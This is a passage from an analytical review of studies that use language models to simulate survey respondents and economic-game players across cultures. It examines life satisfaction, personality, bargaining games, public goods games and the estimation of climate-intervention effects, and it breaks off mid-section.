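The models had overestimated satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa, so in a further test the researchers added a sentence telling Claude that average satisfaction there is usually lower than in most other regions. Claude had previously placed Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe level with or above the United States. It now placed all four significantly below, though not as far below as they were in the survey. Its predictions for Latin America and other regions also changed, although the added sentence did not name them.

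Added context can therefore reduce an error, but here the context included the finding that the simulation was supposed to produce, and a researcher who already knows that finding has less need for the simulation. Powdthavee and Geiger's climate estimates had the same limitation, because they improved substantially only when the prompt included a closely related survey result.

### Personality in the United States and South Korea

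Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak (2023), in *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality*, reach a more favourable conclusion. GPT-4 completed a ten-question test of five personality traits 1,000 times as an American adult in English and 1,000 times as a South Korean adult in Korean. The simulated Koreans scored lower than the simulated Americans on all five traits, as Koreans had in earlier studies of people.

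A model could match all five directions just by giving Koreans slightly lower scores on everything. The sizes of the differences are more informative, and the published averages let us compare them both in points on the test's scale of 2 to 14 and in standard deviations (*d*). The last column comes from a version in which both personas took the test in English.

| American score minus Korean score | People, points | GPT-4, points | People, *d* | GPT-4, *d* | GPT-4 in English only, points |
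|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 1.14 |
| Agreeableness | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 0.14 |
| Emotional stability | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Openness | 2.30 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

GPT-4 understated four of the five differences in points but overstated three of them by about a factor of two in standard deviations. The simulated people within each country varied far less than real people do, so a smaller gap in points became a larger gap in standard deviations.

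The English-only column shows how much of the match came from the language. An American persona scored 12.57 for conscientiousness in English and 11.71 in Korean, and changing the persona to a Korean one lowered the score only to 11.57. Nearly all of the simulated difference in conscientiousness therefore came from the Korean questionnaire, not the persona. Questionnaires may also explain part of the difference between people, since the human studies used a different one in each country. A longer test cited by Niszczota and colleagues found a difference in openness of only 0.08 standard deviations, so 0.99 may be a poor standard for judging the model.

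GPT-4 also gave both nationalities flattering scores. Its simulated Koreans were more extraverted, agreeable and conscientious than the real Americans.

### Policy questions in the Gulf states

*Beyond WEIRD* (2025) compares the survey answers of people and simulated GPT-4 participants from the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates on sustainability, financial literacy and women's employment. The simulated answers were reasonably similar to the human ones on average in all three countries, but across the full set of questions they tended to correlate less strongly with the human answers in the two Gulf states.

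The people GPT-4 simulated were more progressive and more financially literate than real respondents in every country, but the difference was smaller in the Gulf states. We would expect the opposite if the model had a Western default that the persona only partly corrected, since simulated Saudis would then be further from real Saudis than simulated Americans were from real Americans. The persona may have moved the answers a long way in the conservative direction. If so, the simulated gap between Saudis and Americans would be wider than the real one on any question where Americans really are more progressive.

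*Synthetic Policymaking* adds Qatar and newer models, and finds that simulated participants closely matched people in which policies they supported and how they ranked them. A prompt with only a general description of the country produced strong results on policy support, and GPT-4o consistently did better than GPT-5 and DeepSeek. These results are useful to a government that wants to rank proposals, but they are weaker evidence that the models know the Gulf. Some policies may be more popular than others almost everywhere, so a model could rank them correctly from what it knows about other countries.

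### When differences come out too small or too large

Some of the disagreement about whether models shrink or exaggerate national differences comes from how researchers measure them. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) measures how much of the variation in answers a person's group explains. In American data, political views explained about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. When the groups were countries, two Claude models and the larger Llama model exaggerated the importance of country for nearly all of the 32 combinations of question and country.

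This measure rises when countries move apart, but also when the people within each country become more alike. An invented example shows that a model can halve the differences between countries and still seem to exaggerate them:

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of country averages | 0.50 points | 0.25 points |
| Standard deviation of answers within a country | 2.00 points | 0.50 points |
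| Share of variation explained by country | 6% | 20% |

A similar cause may explain the exaggerated differences that Chae and colleagues found when prompts named only the country. Their measure compares the distributions of answers but ignores the order of the options. If nearly all simulated Germans choose option 3 and nearly all simulated Indians choose option 4, the two countries appear almost completely different, although their averages are about one point apart.

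Losing the differences between countries barely affects the usual measures of accuracy. Chae and colleagues calculated the error that would result from giving every country the same answers, the average of the human answers from all six countries in their values survey. It was only about 9% of a typical model's error. The detailed personas that flattened national differences most also usually matched each country's answers best.

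Differences between countries can also shrink for a reason other than measurement, which is that a model with little information about a country gives a typical answer. This is sensible for a forecast. If a forecaster's information has a correlation of 0.5 with the true country averages, the forecasts with the smallest squared error have half the standard deviation of those averages. But a researcher who treats such forecasts as answers from simulated participants will conclude that countries are more alike than they are.

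We expect the problem to be worst for countries that appear least in the training text. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports a related pattern, in which the models' answers varied 70% to 87% as much as people's answers within WEIRD countries but only 11% to 60% as much within others. This unequal spread can create false cultural differences in *d*. In models with 70 billion parameters, the training that makes answers more acceptable to users widened the gap between WEIRD and other countries, so the amount of training text about each country cannot be the only cause.

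The simulated Global Preference Survey also gives reason to doubt that the amount of text alone explains why agreement varies between countries. Simulated answers agreed more closely with people's answers in more economically developed countries, but agreement had no reliable relationship with a country's population or number of internet users. Both are rough measures of how much text a country produces, and neither measures how much foreigners write about it.

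Outsiders writing about a country tend to focus on what makes it seem distinctive, so their text can exaggerate differences. When GPT-4 answered in English as both Koreans and Americans, the Korean personas scored 1.14 points lower on extraversion, nearly three times the human difference, while the human differences in conscientiousness and emotional stability almost disappeared. A stereotype of Koreans as reserved would produce this pattern, although Niszczota and colleagues did not test for one.

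*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* tests for such distortions by having models estimate the moral values of the average person in each of 48 countries. The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as Canada and Australia and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia, according to Dolan (2026) in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa, and the underestimates remained when the researchers used local languages. Such errors would widen the gap between Western and non-Western countries on values where Westerners actually score higher, and narrow or reverse it on values where they score lower.

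The length of the persona also matters. When the prompt gives only a country, the model has nothing else to base its answer on and may give the same answer for every simulated citizen. A long profile can dilute the country's influence. Chae and colleagues built their detailed personas from a shared list of traits, which probably flattened national differences further. But the life-satisfaction study used the profiles of real respondents, and its national differences were still much too small.

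For levels, the evidence more broadly supports the prediction that differences between countries come out too small. Measured in scale points, this holds for life satisfaction, four of the five personality traits and the everyday norms that Eriksson and colleagues studied. The prediction of exaggerated differences holds mainly in the narrower sense that models make people within a country too similar, and sometimes for a trait that fits a national stereotype. Both predictions assume that models get the direction of a difference right, but in the simulated Global Preference Survey, about 42% of the differences between cultural groups went in the wrong direction.

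## Economic games played as members of other societies

Some of the largest reported differences from Western participants come from small groups of foragers and herders, which national surveys seldom single out. In *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) tried to simulate six of these societies in economic games. Field experiments with remote groups are slow and expensive, and can disrupt people's lives. Even rough predictions from a model could help researchers find faults in an experiment before they travel.

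### Profiles built from web pages

The Hadza of Tanzania and the Aché of Paraguay are hunter-gatherers, and the Orma of Kenya are herders. The Machiguenga of Peru, the Tsimané of Bolivia and the Yanomami of Venezuela and Brazil grow much of their own food in the Amazon. González Bonorino and colleagues call their simulated members Synthetic Cultural Agents, and built each one in four steps:

1. A program searched Google for what characterizes the society and saved the text of the top results.
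2. It cut the text into overlapping passages of about 2,000 words and selected the ten most relevant.
3. A language model such as GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus used these passages to write a profile covering the society's way of life, economy, kinship, politics and values.
4. GPT-3.5 received the profile and an instruction to answer as a representative member of the society.

This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, gives the model much more information than a country's name would, and researchers can check the sources. For the Hadza, the sources included Wikipedia, National Geographic and a blog post that called their lifestyle "depression-proof". González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge that WEIRD people wrote most of the material.

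Each agent answered every question in the two bargaining games 100 times. All 100 answers came from the same profile, so they represent one typical member of a society, not the range of people in it. GPT-3.5 also played without a profile, as a stand-in for WEIRD participants.

### Giving money away

In the dictator game, a person decides how much of a sum to give to somebody else. González Bonorino and colleagues instead proposed a split of $10, which they described as a day's earnings, and asked the agent to accept or refuse it. They tested 11 splits, from giving nothing to giving everything. The revised version of the paper, *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, lists the results beside a summary of earlier experiments with people:

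| Society | Average gift, people | Most common gift, people | Agent agrees to give nothing | Agent agrees to give half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza | 20–30% | 0–10% | 7% | 2% |
| Orma | 40–50% | 50% | 11% | 4% |
| Tsimané | 41% | 50% | 21% | 3% |
| Machiguenga | No data | No data | 20% | 4% |
| Aché | No data | No data | 3% | 0% |
| Yanomami | No data | No data | 1% | 0% |

Across all six societies, the agents refused about 97% of the splits. A person playing the dictator has to choose one split, so we cannot compare these answers with what people give.

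González Bonorino and colleagues emphasize that the Machiguenga and Tsimané agents were more likely than the Aché agent to agree to give nothing. This fits anthropologists' accounts, in which the Machiguenga and Tsimané cooperate mainly within families and the Aché share meat widely. But there are no human dictator game results for the Machiguenga or Aché to confirm the difference.

The Hadza are a better test because they gave less than the Orma in the game, despite their strong and well-known ethic of sharing. The Hadza agent agreed slightly less often than the Orma agent to give nothing. This reverses the human result, although a difference this small could be chance. A model that infers generosity from a description of Hadza food sharing would make this mistake.

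The comparison with the Tsimané depends on which human study we use. The table shows them giving 41%, but in the second round of experiments in small-scale societies they gave about as little as the Hadza.

### Offers and rejections

In the ultimatum game, González Bonorino and colleagues asked the agents whether they would make each possible offer and whether they would accept it. The table shows the average of all the offers agents were willing to make, with each counted as one offer. The human offers are approximate because the paper describes some of the same figures as averages in one place and medians in another.

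| Society | Typical offer, people | Average offer, agent | Offers rejected, people | 10% offers rejected, agent | Even splits rejected, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza | 26% | 55% | 24% | 87% | 17% |
| Machiguenga | 25% | 57% | 5% | 49% | 43% |
| Tsimané | 30% | 56% | 0% | 86% | 41% |
| Orma | 31% | 58% | 4% | 80% | 46% |
| Aché | 40% | 55% | 0% | 87% | 39% |
| Yanomami | No data | 46% | No data | 97% | 63% |

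The agents' offers were too generous and too similar across societies. In the five societies with human data, people's typical offers differed by 15 percentage points, but the agents' averages differed by about four. The Machiguenga agent was more willing to offer half than the Aché agent, although real Machiguenga offers were the lowest of the five and Aché offers were the highest.

Rejections provide the best evidence for the method because they show how much a larger offer increases acceptance. The Hadza agent accepted 13% of the smallest positive offers and 83% of even splits, while the Machiguenga agent accepted 51% and 57%. Real Hadza rejected 43% of offers of up to a fifth of the money, and real Machiguenga rejected 10%. The Hadza agent thus rejected more low offers than the Machiguenga agent, as in the real societies, but both agents rejected far more of them than people did.

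The method did worse with the Tsimané, who accepted even low offers, while the Tsimané agent rejected most low offers, as Western students often do. The text of the revised paper reports that the Hadza agent rejected low offers significantly more often than both the Machiguenga and Tsimané agents, but the paper's table of tests shows a significant difference only from the Machiguenga agent.

Some agents also turned down generous offers. The Hadza agent refused $6 out of $10 on the grounds that receiving more than the proposer would violate Hadza equality, and the Aché agent refused the whole $10 in 31% of trials. People in some small-scale societies reject very generous offers, but González Bonorino and colleagues report no rejections among Aché people.

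Without a profile, GPT-3.5 was a poor substitute for Western participants. It rejected nearly every offer of half the money or less, whereas Western responders normally accept an even split. Because the model was already wrong about Western behavior before the profiles were added, it is hard to tell how much of each remaining error is specific to the society in the profile.

### Keeping what one has

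The third experiment concerned the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more once one owns it. Researchers usually test it by giving people one of two items at random and offering to exchange it for the other. If ownership makes no difference, about half should trade. Of the six societies, only the Hadza have taken part in such an experiment, which used lighters and packets of biscuits.

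González Bonorino and colleagues tried the procedure in conversations with an Aché agent, using pictures of palm pith and guava. In one, the agent received palm pith and declined to exchange it for guava. In another, the agent preferred palm pith but received guava, and again declined to exchange. These refusals could reflect an endowment effect, or a chatbot's training to be polite, which might make it decline to return a gift. Two conversations cannot distinguish these explanations, and no one has run the experiment with real Aché.

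### Whether the resemblance validates the method

The 2025 version of the paper concludes that agreement with human studies "validates the potential of LLMs in behavioral research". The revised version calls the work only a proof of concept. It also states that the method "does not meet the data leakage validation standard" proposed by the economist Jens Ludwig and colleagues, which requires that the human results used as a check be absent from the model's training text. The published ultimatum games with the Hadza and Machiguenga are well known, so GPT-3.5 may have learned about the contrast it reproduced best. The web search could also have returned pages describing the experiments.

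The authors reply that even "regurgitation" is useful if it makes an agent represent its society better. They say they intend the method for pilot studies and developing hypotheses, not as a replacement for human participants. This defence is reasonable if the researcher only wants to check whether the instructions are clear, but less convincing if the aim is to predict behaviour. A team that relied on the agents would expect the Tsimané to reject most low offers, and might design its experiment around rejections that would not occur.

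Recall also cannot be the main problem, because it would make the agents look more accurate than they are, and most of their answers are far from the human results. The more basic weakness is that the authors judge agreement qualitatively, by looking for an absence of pure selfishness, differences between societies, and signs that economic and social conditions affect behaviour. Almost any six profiles that produced different answers would meet the first two criteria. The paper's significance tests show that the profiles changed the answers, but don't establish whether the changes were in the right direction.

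The paper also suggests that the high rejection rates might reflect recent contact with markets, which the web pages could describe and the older experiments would have missed. That is possible, but if a match is taken as support for the method and a mismatch as a sign that the society has changed, the existing human data cannot count against the method.

Nobody can yet check the Yanomami results. As a dictator, the Yanomami agent agreed to give nothing in one of 100 trials, whereas a purely selfish dictator would always agree to it. González Bonorino and colleagues nevertheless describe this agent as the closest to pure self-interest when dividing money. As a responder, it rejected 91% of offers between 10% and 30%. They speculate that the Yanomami might see an anonymous exchange as creating unwanted obligations. They propose a much better test, which is to simulate a society that has never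 taken part in such experiments and only then run the experiments with its members.

### Punishment without cooperation

Public goods games test an effect more clearly, because researchers can compare the same game with and without punishment. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested six sizes of Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5 on the design that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter had used with people in 16 cities, with the same payoffs and cost of punishment.

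The table gives average contributions in the last round. The final column shows how much more punishment a player received for each extra token contributed. A positive number means the agents tended to give more punishment to players who contributed more.

| Player | Without punishment | With punishment | Change | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | +12.2 | Not reported |
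| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 9.8 | 9.5 | −0.3 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | −2.2 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −2.3 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | −2.0 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | −2.2 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

None of the models could have matched the human increase, because contributions cannot exceed 20 tokens and even the 32-billion model started at 8. In people, punishment works partly by keeping contributions from falling. Without punishment, human contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens per round in Teo's comparison data, while the models' average contributions rose slightly. The 20-token limit does not explain, however, why punishment lowered the models' contributions. Bin Tareaf also found lower final contributions with punishment in four of nine models.

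The size of the decrease depended on the wording. Teo also called the penalty a "fee", "points" or a "punishment" instead of a "deduction", without changing its cost. Compared with the game without punishment, the change ranged from a decrease of 6.6 tokens in one model to an increase of 0.5 in another. None of the labels produced an increase close to the human one.

The choice of human comparison matters more. Teo compares the models' contributions without punishment with those of 96 people in St. Gallen, Switzerland. The 12-token increase comes from earlier studies, and Teo does not say which city it describes. In Athens, adding punishment left average contributions at about 6 tokens. A model that responds little to punishment would therefore look badly wrong compared with one city and fairly accurate compared with another, even though Teo never asked it to answer as a person from either.

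*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, 2025) tested 360 versions of the game with 7,100 people. Punishment consistently raised contributions, though its effect on earnings ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss. The direction of the effect on contributions seems robust to changes in the rules, at least among these participants, so the models' decrease is harder to attribute to the design of one game.

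Three of Teo's models punished high contributors, as some people did in Athens and Muscat, but without the signs of revenge seen in people. The punishment an agent received was almost unrelated to the punishment it gave in the next round, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.12. Two of the three models already punished high contributors in the first round, before any agent had been punished.

This difference matters if researchers want to use the model to test a remedy. Changing the rules so that players could not retaliate might reduce antisocial punishment in Athens, but would probably have little effect on a model that was not retaliating. A researcher who had matched the model to Athens on the amount of antisocial punishment could then wrongly conclude that the remedy does not work.

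Teo warns that the targeting results changed with model size and wording. The software also recorded zero punishment whenever it could not read a decision, so the true amount of punishment may be higher.

Other agents have responded to punishment more like people. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) used GPT-4o to simulate an experiment in which people placed more trust in someone who had paid to punish another player's selfishness. Every agent punished when the agents had no personas. When they had personas and were prompted to consider what kind of person their partner was, they sent significantly more money to punishers than to non-punishers. However, Cross and colleagues added components to the agents until the published effect appeared, and the prompt that worked directed the agents' attention to the trait that punishment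 was supposed to reveal. They did not test whether the same agents could represent people from different societies.

### Whether stronger models play more like people

GPT-3.5 and Qwen 2.5 are old or small models, and stronger ones can be better at a game without playing it more like people do. Game theorists often compare players with a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player could earn more by changing only their own choice. In a public goods game played by purely selfish people, this means contributing nothing. No society in the early cross-cultural experiments behaved as pure self-interest predicts, so a model that plays closer to that prediction becomes less like the people in all of those societies.

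Language models can play closer to the theoretical solution of a game than people do. In one guessing game, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others average 50, the best guess is about 33. If everyone guesses 33, the best guess is 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to the theoretical solution, 0. People's first guesses average about 37. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026), a review of comparisons between models and people in games, cites an experiment in which leading models guessed about 18. It also describes an ultimatum experiment in which models with greater reasoning ability played closer to the theoretical solution than to the human results.

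Training a model to reason at length seems to make it follow the payoffs more closely. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models become free riders in public goods games. But in one game in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), cooperating earns a player more whatever the other player does. The reasoning models, which included GPT-5.2 and a Claude 4.6 model, cooperated in every round of that game, while models without reasoning often did not. Reasoning could therefore make a model more human-like in games where most people also choose the more profitable option.

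Larger models can behave more like people on some measures. People tend to contribute more to a public good when they expect others to do so. In Teo's experiments, when the other players contributed one more token, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model contributed 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more, close to the 0.5 to 0.7 typical of people who cooperate conditionally. The 1.5-billion-parameter model contributed only 0.12 to 0.23 tokens more. But the larger model did not reproduce the decline in people's contributions over ten rounds.

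*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest comparison, testing 25 models in 38 games. The models performed similarly in coordination and strategic reasoning, but their cooperation rates in prisoner's dilemmas and similar games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Affonso judges that some models cooperated less than any human population studied, and others more than any representative sample has sustained.

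Which company made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. Cooperation fell from 50% in OpenAI's older small model to 1.5% in its newer one, but rose from 8% to 57% between Google's. A finding that models are "too cooperative" or "too selfish" may therefore describe only one company's training at one time.

The models also differed from people in the final round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, when players have an incentive to defect. People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time at that point. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time despite this incentive, while Gemini 3 Pro, which had mostly cooperated until then, stopped cooperating entirely.

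The exact cooperation rates are less certain than the range suggests. The leading models played only against programmed opponents, and played each game once against each opponent. Smaller models also played one another. A model that returns cooperation will cooperate more against cooperative opponents, but this does not explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, because it cooperated only 2% of the time even after its opponent had cooperated.

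The newest models in Affonso's comparison were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all from before May 2026. Cooperation changed so much between generations that these results are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. In the comparisons of stronger and weaker models, the models were also not asked to play as members of particular societies. González Bonorino and colleagues tried GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus as players and found no significant gains in "reasoning or coherence", but they do not report whether the stronger models came closer to the human results.

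## Effects of interventions across countries, and correction with human data

*When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong* (Li and Ji, 2026) is the most direct test so far of whether models reproduce effects outside the West. It uses 11 attempts to change people's views and behaviour on climate change. The revised version is titled *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*.

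### Eleven climate interventions in 62 countries

The human results come from an online experiment in 63 countries, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024). Each participant was randomly assigned to one of 11 interventions or to a control group, which read a passage from *Great Expectations*. In one intervention, participants were told that 99% of climate scientists agree that climate change is happening, mainly because of human activity. In another, they were asked to write a letter to a child who would read it in 25 years. Participants then rated statements about climate change (belief) and climate policies (policy support) from 0 to 100. They could also plant up to eight real trees, one for each page they completed of a tedious number-searching task (action).

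Li and Ji used three small, inexpensive models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, to simulate all 59,508 people in the data. They counted Taiwan with China, which left 62 countries. Each prompt described a real participant's country, age, gender, education, possessions and political views. Prompts for people in the treatment groups also included the text of the intervention.

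Li and Ji then measured two kinds of error. The individual error is the average gap between a person's real and simulated answers, and a small one indicates statistical realism. The effect error is the gap between the real and simulated average treatment effects in a country. For comparison, they predicted the answers with two ordinary regressions. The table gives the errors in points out of 100, with ranges covering the two regressions and the three models.

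| Outcome | Individual error, regressions | Individual error, models | Effect error, regressions | Effect error, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 15.3–15.4 | 16.0–18.0 | 3.0 | 6.5–12.5 |
| Policy support | 13.9–14.1 | 15.2–17.2 | 2.9 | 3.3–6.5 |
| Action | 39.7–41.5 | 40.7–43.2 | 7.0–7.2 | 8.4–16.4 |
| Average | 23.0–23.7 | 24.3–26.1 | 4.3–4.4 | 8.7–9.4 |

The models' individual errors were only 7% larger than the regressions', but their effect errors were about twice as large. This comparison somewhat favors the regressions, because they had learned from the answers of people in every condition, including those who received the interventions, while the models had only the text.

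How well the model matched individual answers in a country was only weakly related to how well it estimated effects there. Li and Ji report a rank correlation of 0.10 between the two errors across countries. Only three of the ten countries where GPT-4o-mini matched individual answers best were also among its ten best for estimating effects. Two random lists of ten from the 62 countries would share one or two on average.

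Li and Ji repeated the simulation with two other climate experiments. In a 27-country experiment on the scientific consensus, the average effect error was 3.2 points, and the models did about as well as the regressions. In a 12-country experiment on six ways to protect people against climate disinformation, the average effect error was 26.5 points. So even within climate psychology, the size of the errors in one experiment is little help in predicting their size in another.

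### Where the exaggeration comes from

Most of GPT-4o-mini's error on belief and policy support came from overstating the effects of interventions. The table shows the overstatement, in points, for three types of intervention.

| Type of intervention | Example | Belief | Policy support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagining or writing about a situation | A letter to a child | 10.1 | 6.2 |
| Factual argument | The scientific consensus | 8.1 | 5.5 |
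| Appeal to shared norms or identity | More and more people in your country are concerned | 3.3 | 3.8 |

This averages about 7 points for belief across the 11 interventions. In people, the most effective intervention raised belief by only 2.3 points, and the largest effect on policy support was 2.6 points.

Li and Ji suggest that the imagining and writing exercises depend on personal experience that the prompt does not contain. A simpler difference is that the model never wrote the letter to a child. It received the instructions and went straight to the ratings, whereas people typically spent almost six minutes on the letter, as Doell, Todorova and colleagues (2024) report in *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*.

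The profiles may have added to the exaggeration. They included each person's estimate of what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, and people gave this estimate after the intervention. Someone who had just read that the figure was 99% would probably give a high estimate, so the profile could already contain part of the effect the model was supposed to predict.

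Li and Ji rewrote three of the texts to test whether the model was responding to an intervention's argument or only to its topic. One version of each kept the meaning, another removed the persuasive content, and a third reversed it. The reversed consensus message, which blamed warming on natural cycles, reduced GPT-4o-mini's overstatement of the effect on belief by 4.5 points, so the model was at least partly responding to the argument. Reversing an exercise in which people imagine their lives in 2030 reduced the overstatement by only 1.1 points, perhaps because the new text still described heatwaves and extinctions. Nobody showed the reversed texts to people, so these reductions show that the model predicted smaller effects but not whether its predictions were more accurate.

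The same changes did not consistently affect the simulated tree planting, which seemed to follow the model's beliefs too closely (a correlation of 0.39, against 0.11 in people). Li and Ji tried to weaken this link by telling the model that behaviour often changes less than opinions. The error in tree planting fell by 12% for the consensus message but almost quadrupled for the 2030 exercise, because the model now understated the effect.

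Some of the mismatch comes from the design of the human experiment. Tree planting took time, and the interventions that reduced it were the ones that took longest. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time people had already spent, five of the interventions appeared to increase tree planting. A model does not get tired or run short of time, so it could not reproduce this part of the human result.

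*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) examines another possible source of error, in which the text of an intervention changes what kind of person the model simulates. A prompt that mentions writing to a future generation might lead the model to simulate someone who already cares about the climate. The paper proposes checking for this by adding a question that the treatment cannot affect, such as whether the person voted in the last election. If the answers differ between conditions, the model is simulating different people. Adding relevant characteristics to the persona substantially reduced the problem.

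### What better prompts improved

Li and Ji also tested two more elaborate prompts, which they selected using only the control group's answers. One added the real answers of six similar people from the same country and condition. The other had the model infer the person's environmental values and sense of responsibility from the profile before answering.

The prompt with real answers came closest to people's individual answers in the control group, so a researcher who chose a prompt for its realism would have chosen this one. But it raised Claude's effect error for tree planting from 8.4 points to 44.2, and Gemini's from 16.4 to 36.7.

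Prompting the models to infer values first barely improved individual answers in the control group, but it reduced errors in the estimated effects by 34% to 43% in all three models. In GPT-4o-mini, the error for belief fell from 7.8 points to 3.9. The same prompt raised the correlation between belief and action to 0.75, even further from the human figure. In both of the other climate experiments, it gave the most accurate effects but the least accurate individual answers.

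Inferring values from the profile may improve accuracy by keeping the simulated person the same in every condition. Or the prompt may only make the simulated effects smaller. The real effects were so close to zero that any prompt that shrinks the simulated ones will seem more accurate, even if it doesn't help the model predict which interventions work.

For GPT-4o-mini, both prompts improved individual answers most in richer countries with more internet access and less inequality. The model had started with larger individual errors in those countries, so this pattern doesn't necessarily mean a growing bias toward the West. Its initial error was 1.2 points larger in members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, than elsewhere. Prompting it to infer values reduced the error by 1.6 points more in OECD countries, which left the two groups nearly equal. With Gemini and Claude, the same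 prompt left errors more than a point smaller in OECD countries than elsewhere.

Improvements in GPT-4o-mini's effect estimates were unrelated to any country characteristic that Li and Ji examined. Gemini's estimates improved more in OECD countries with both prompts, while Claude's improved more outside the OECD when it inferred values first. These results therefore give no general rule about which countries' estimates improve more with a better prompt.

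### How precise the human results are

The effect error compares a simulated effect with a measured one, and the measured effect is itself uncertain. With 59,508 people, 62 countries and 12 conditions, there are only about 80 people per condition in an average country. The standard errors below are this report's own calculation, and assume that answers have a standard deviation of 25 points:

standard error = 25 × √(2 / people per condition)

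| Country | Participants | People per condition | Standard error of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8,253 | 688 | 1.3 points |
| Average across countries | 960 | 80 | 4.0 points |
| Median country | about 620 | 52 | 4.9 points |
| Kenya | 409 | 34 | 6.1 points |
| Tanzania | 104 | 9 | 12.0 points |

The uncertainty is probably greater for tree planting. About half of the participants completed all eight pages, and the overall average was 5.2, so the rest averaged only about 2.3. This gap implies a standard deviation of at least 35 points.

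Part of every effect error is therefore sampling noise. The next table shows the average error we would expect from three imaginary models if the true effect were 2 points in every country and the standard error were 4.

| Imaginary model | Predicted effect | Expected average error |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true effect | 2 points | 3.2 points |
| Always predicts no effect | 0 points | 3.6 points |
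| Overstates the effect by 6 points | 8 points | 6.2 points |

These models do exaggerate effects, since noise cannot explain errors of around 9 points and mostly cancels out when we average the overstatement over 62 countries. But because of the noise, the experiment can barely distinguish a model that predicts the true effects from one that always predicts zero. The regressions' average error of about 4.3 points may be close to the best any method could achieve with these data. Noise also weakens the correlation between realism and effect accuracy, so the true correlation across countries could be somewhat stronger than 0.10.

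Differences between individual countries are even less certain. Vlasceanu and colleagues note that the consensus message increased policy support by 9% in Romania and reduced it by 5% in Canada. Under the same assumption, the standard error is about 6 points in Romania and 3.6 in Canada. These are also only two results from hundreds of combinations of country and intervention, so a model that predicted the same small effect in both countries could easily be right.

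Researchers would need about 2,450 people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect in one country, and even the American sample is smaller than that.

Dropout may have distorted some of the human effects too. In Doell and colleagues' figures, 74% of the control group remained after exclusions, compared with 63% of the people who had to write a letter to a child. Those who finished the letter may have cared more about the climate to begin with, which would make the letter seem more effective than it was.

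Experts also find these effects hard to predict. In a related study, academics predicted the American results for belief and policy support better than the general public did, but neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting.

### Which predictions the errors support

The models overstated effects by far more than people's responses could plausibly differ between countries, and they linked beliefs to actions more closely than people do. Both errors can be explained without cultural differences, so the results fit best with errors that come from the models' own tendencies.

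The evidence that the models give the American effect everywhere is weaker. Vlasceanu and colleagues found that the best interventions had much stronger effects on belief and policy support in the United States and other WEIRD countries than in the whole sample, so a model that had learned only the American effect should make larger errors elsewhere. With the original prompt, effect errors were smaller in OECD countries than in other countries by 1.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and 2.3 points for Claude, but almost the same for Gemini. Samples outside the OECD also tended to be smaller, so extra noise could account for some of the gap.

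Li and Ji compared countries by OECD membership, internet access, English proficiency and inequality, and they used only the size of the errors, not their direction. Their comparison therefore cannot show whether overstatement grows with cultural distance.

They found that countries accounted for much more of the variation in effect errors (12% to 16%) than in individual errors (about 1%). They take this as a sign that causal accuracy really differs between countries. But some of the variation between countries may come from how they calculated the effects. All 11 effects in a country use the same control group, so if that group happens to give unusually low answers, all 11 interventions will seem more effective there. This would make the errors within a country resemble each other even if the model were equally accurate everywhere.

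The results provide little evidence on whether models recall published findings or exaggerate cultural differences. The training text could have included published results for these interventions, but the real effects are so small that recalling them is unlikely to produce an overstatement of 7 points.

### Correcting a simulation with human data

*This human study did not involve human subjects* distinguishes two ways of justifying a simulation. Researchers can show that a model matches people in one experiment and assume it will match them in a similar one, but this doesn't guarantee unbiased results. Or they can run the new experiment on a small human sample and use that data to correct the simulation statistically.

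One method of correction is prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) cites it in connection with simulated surveys. The researcher simulates a large sample, and also simulates each person in a small human experiment. The difference between the human and simulated results in the small experiment then corrects the large simulation:

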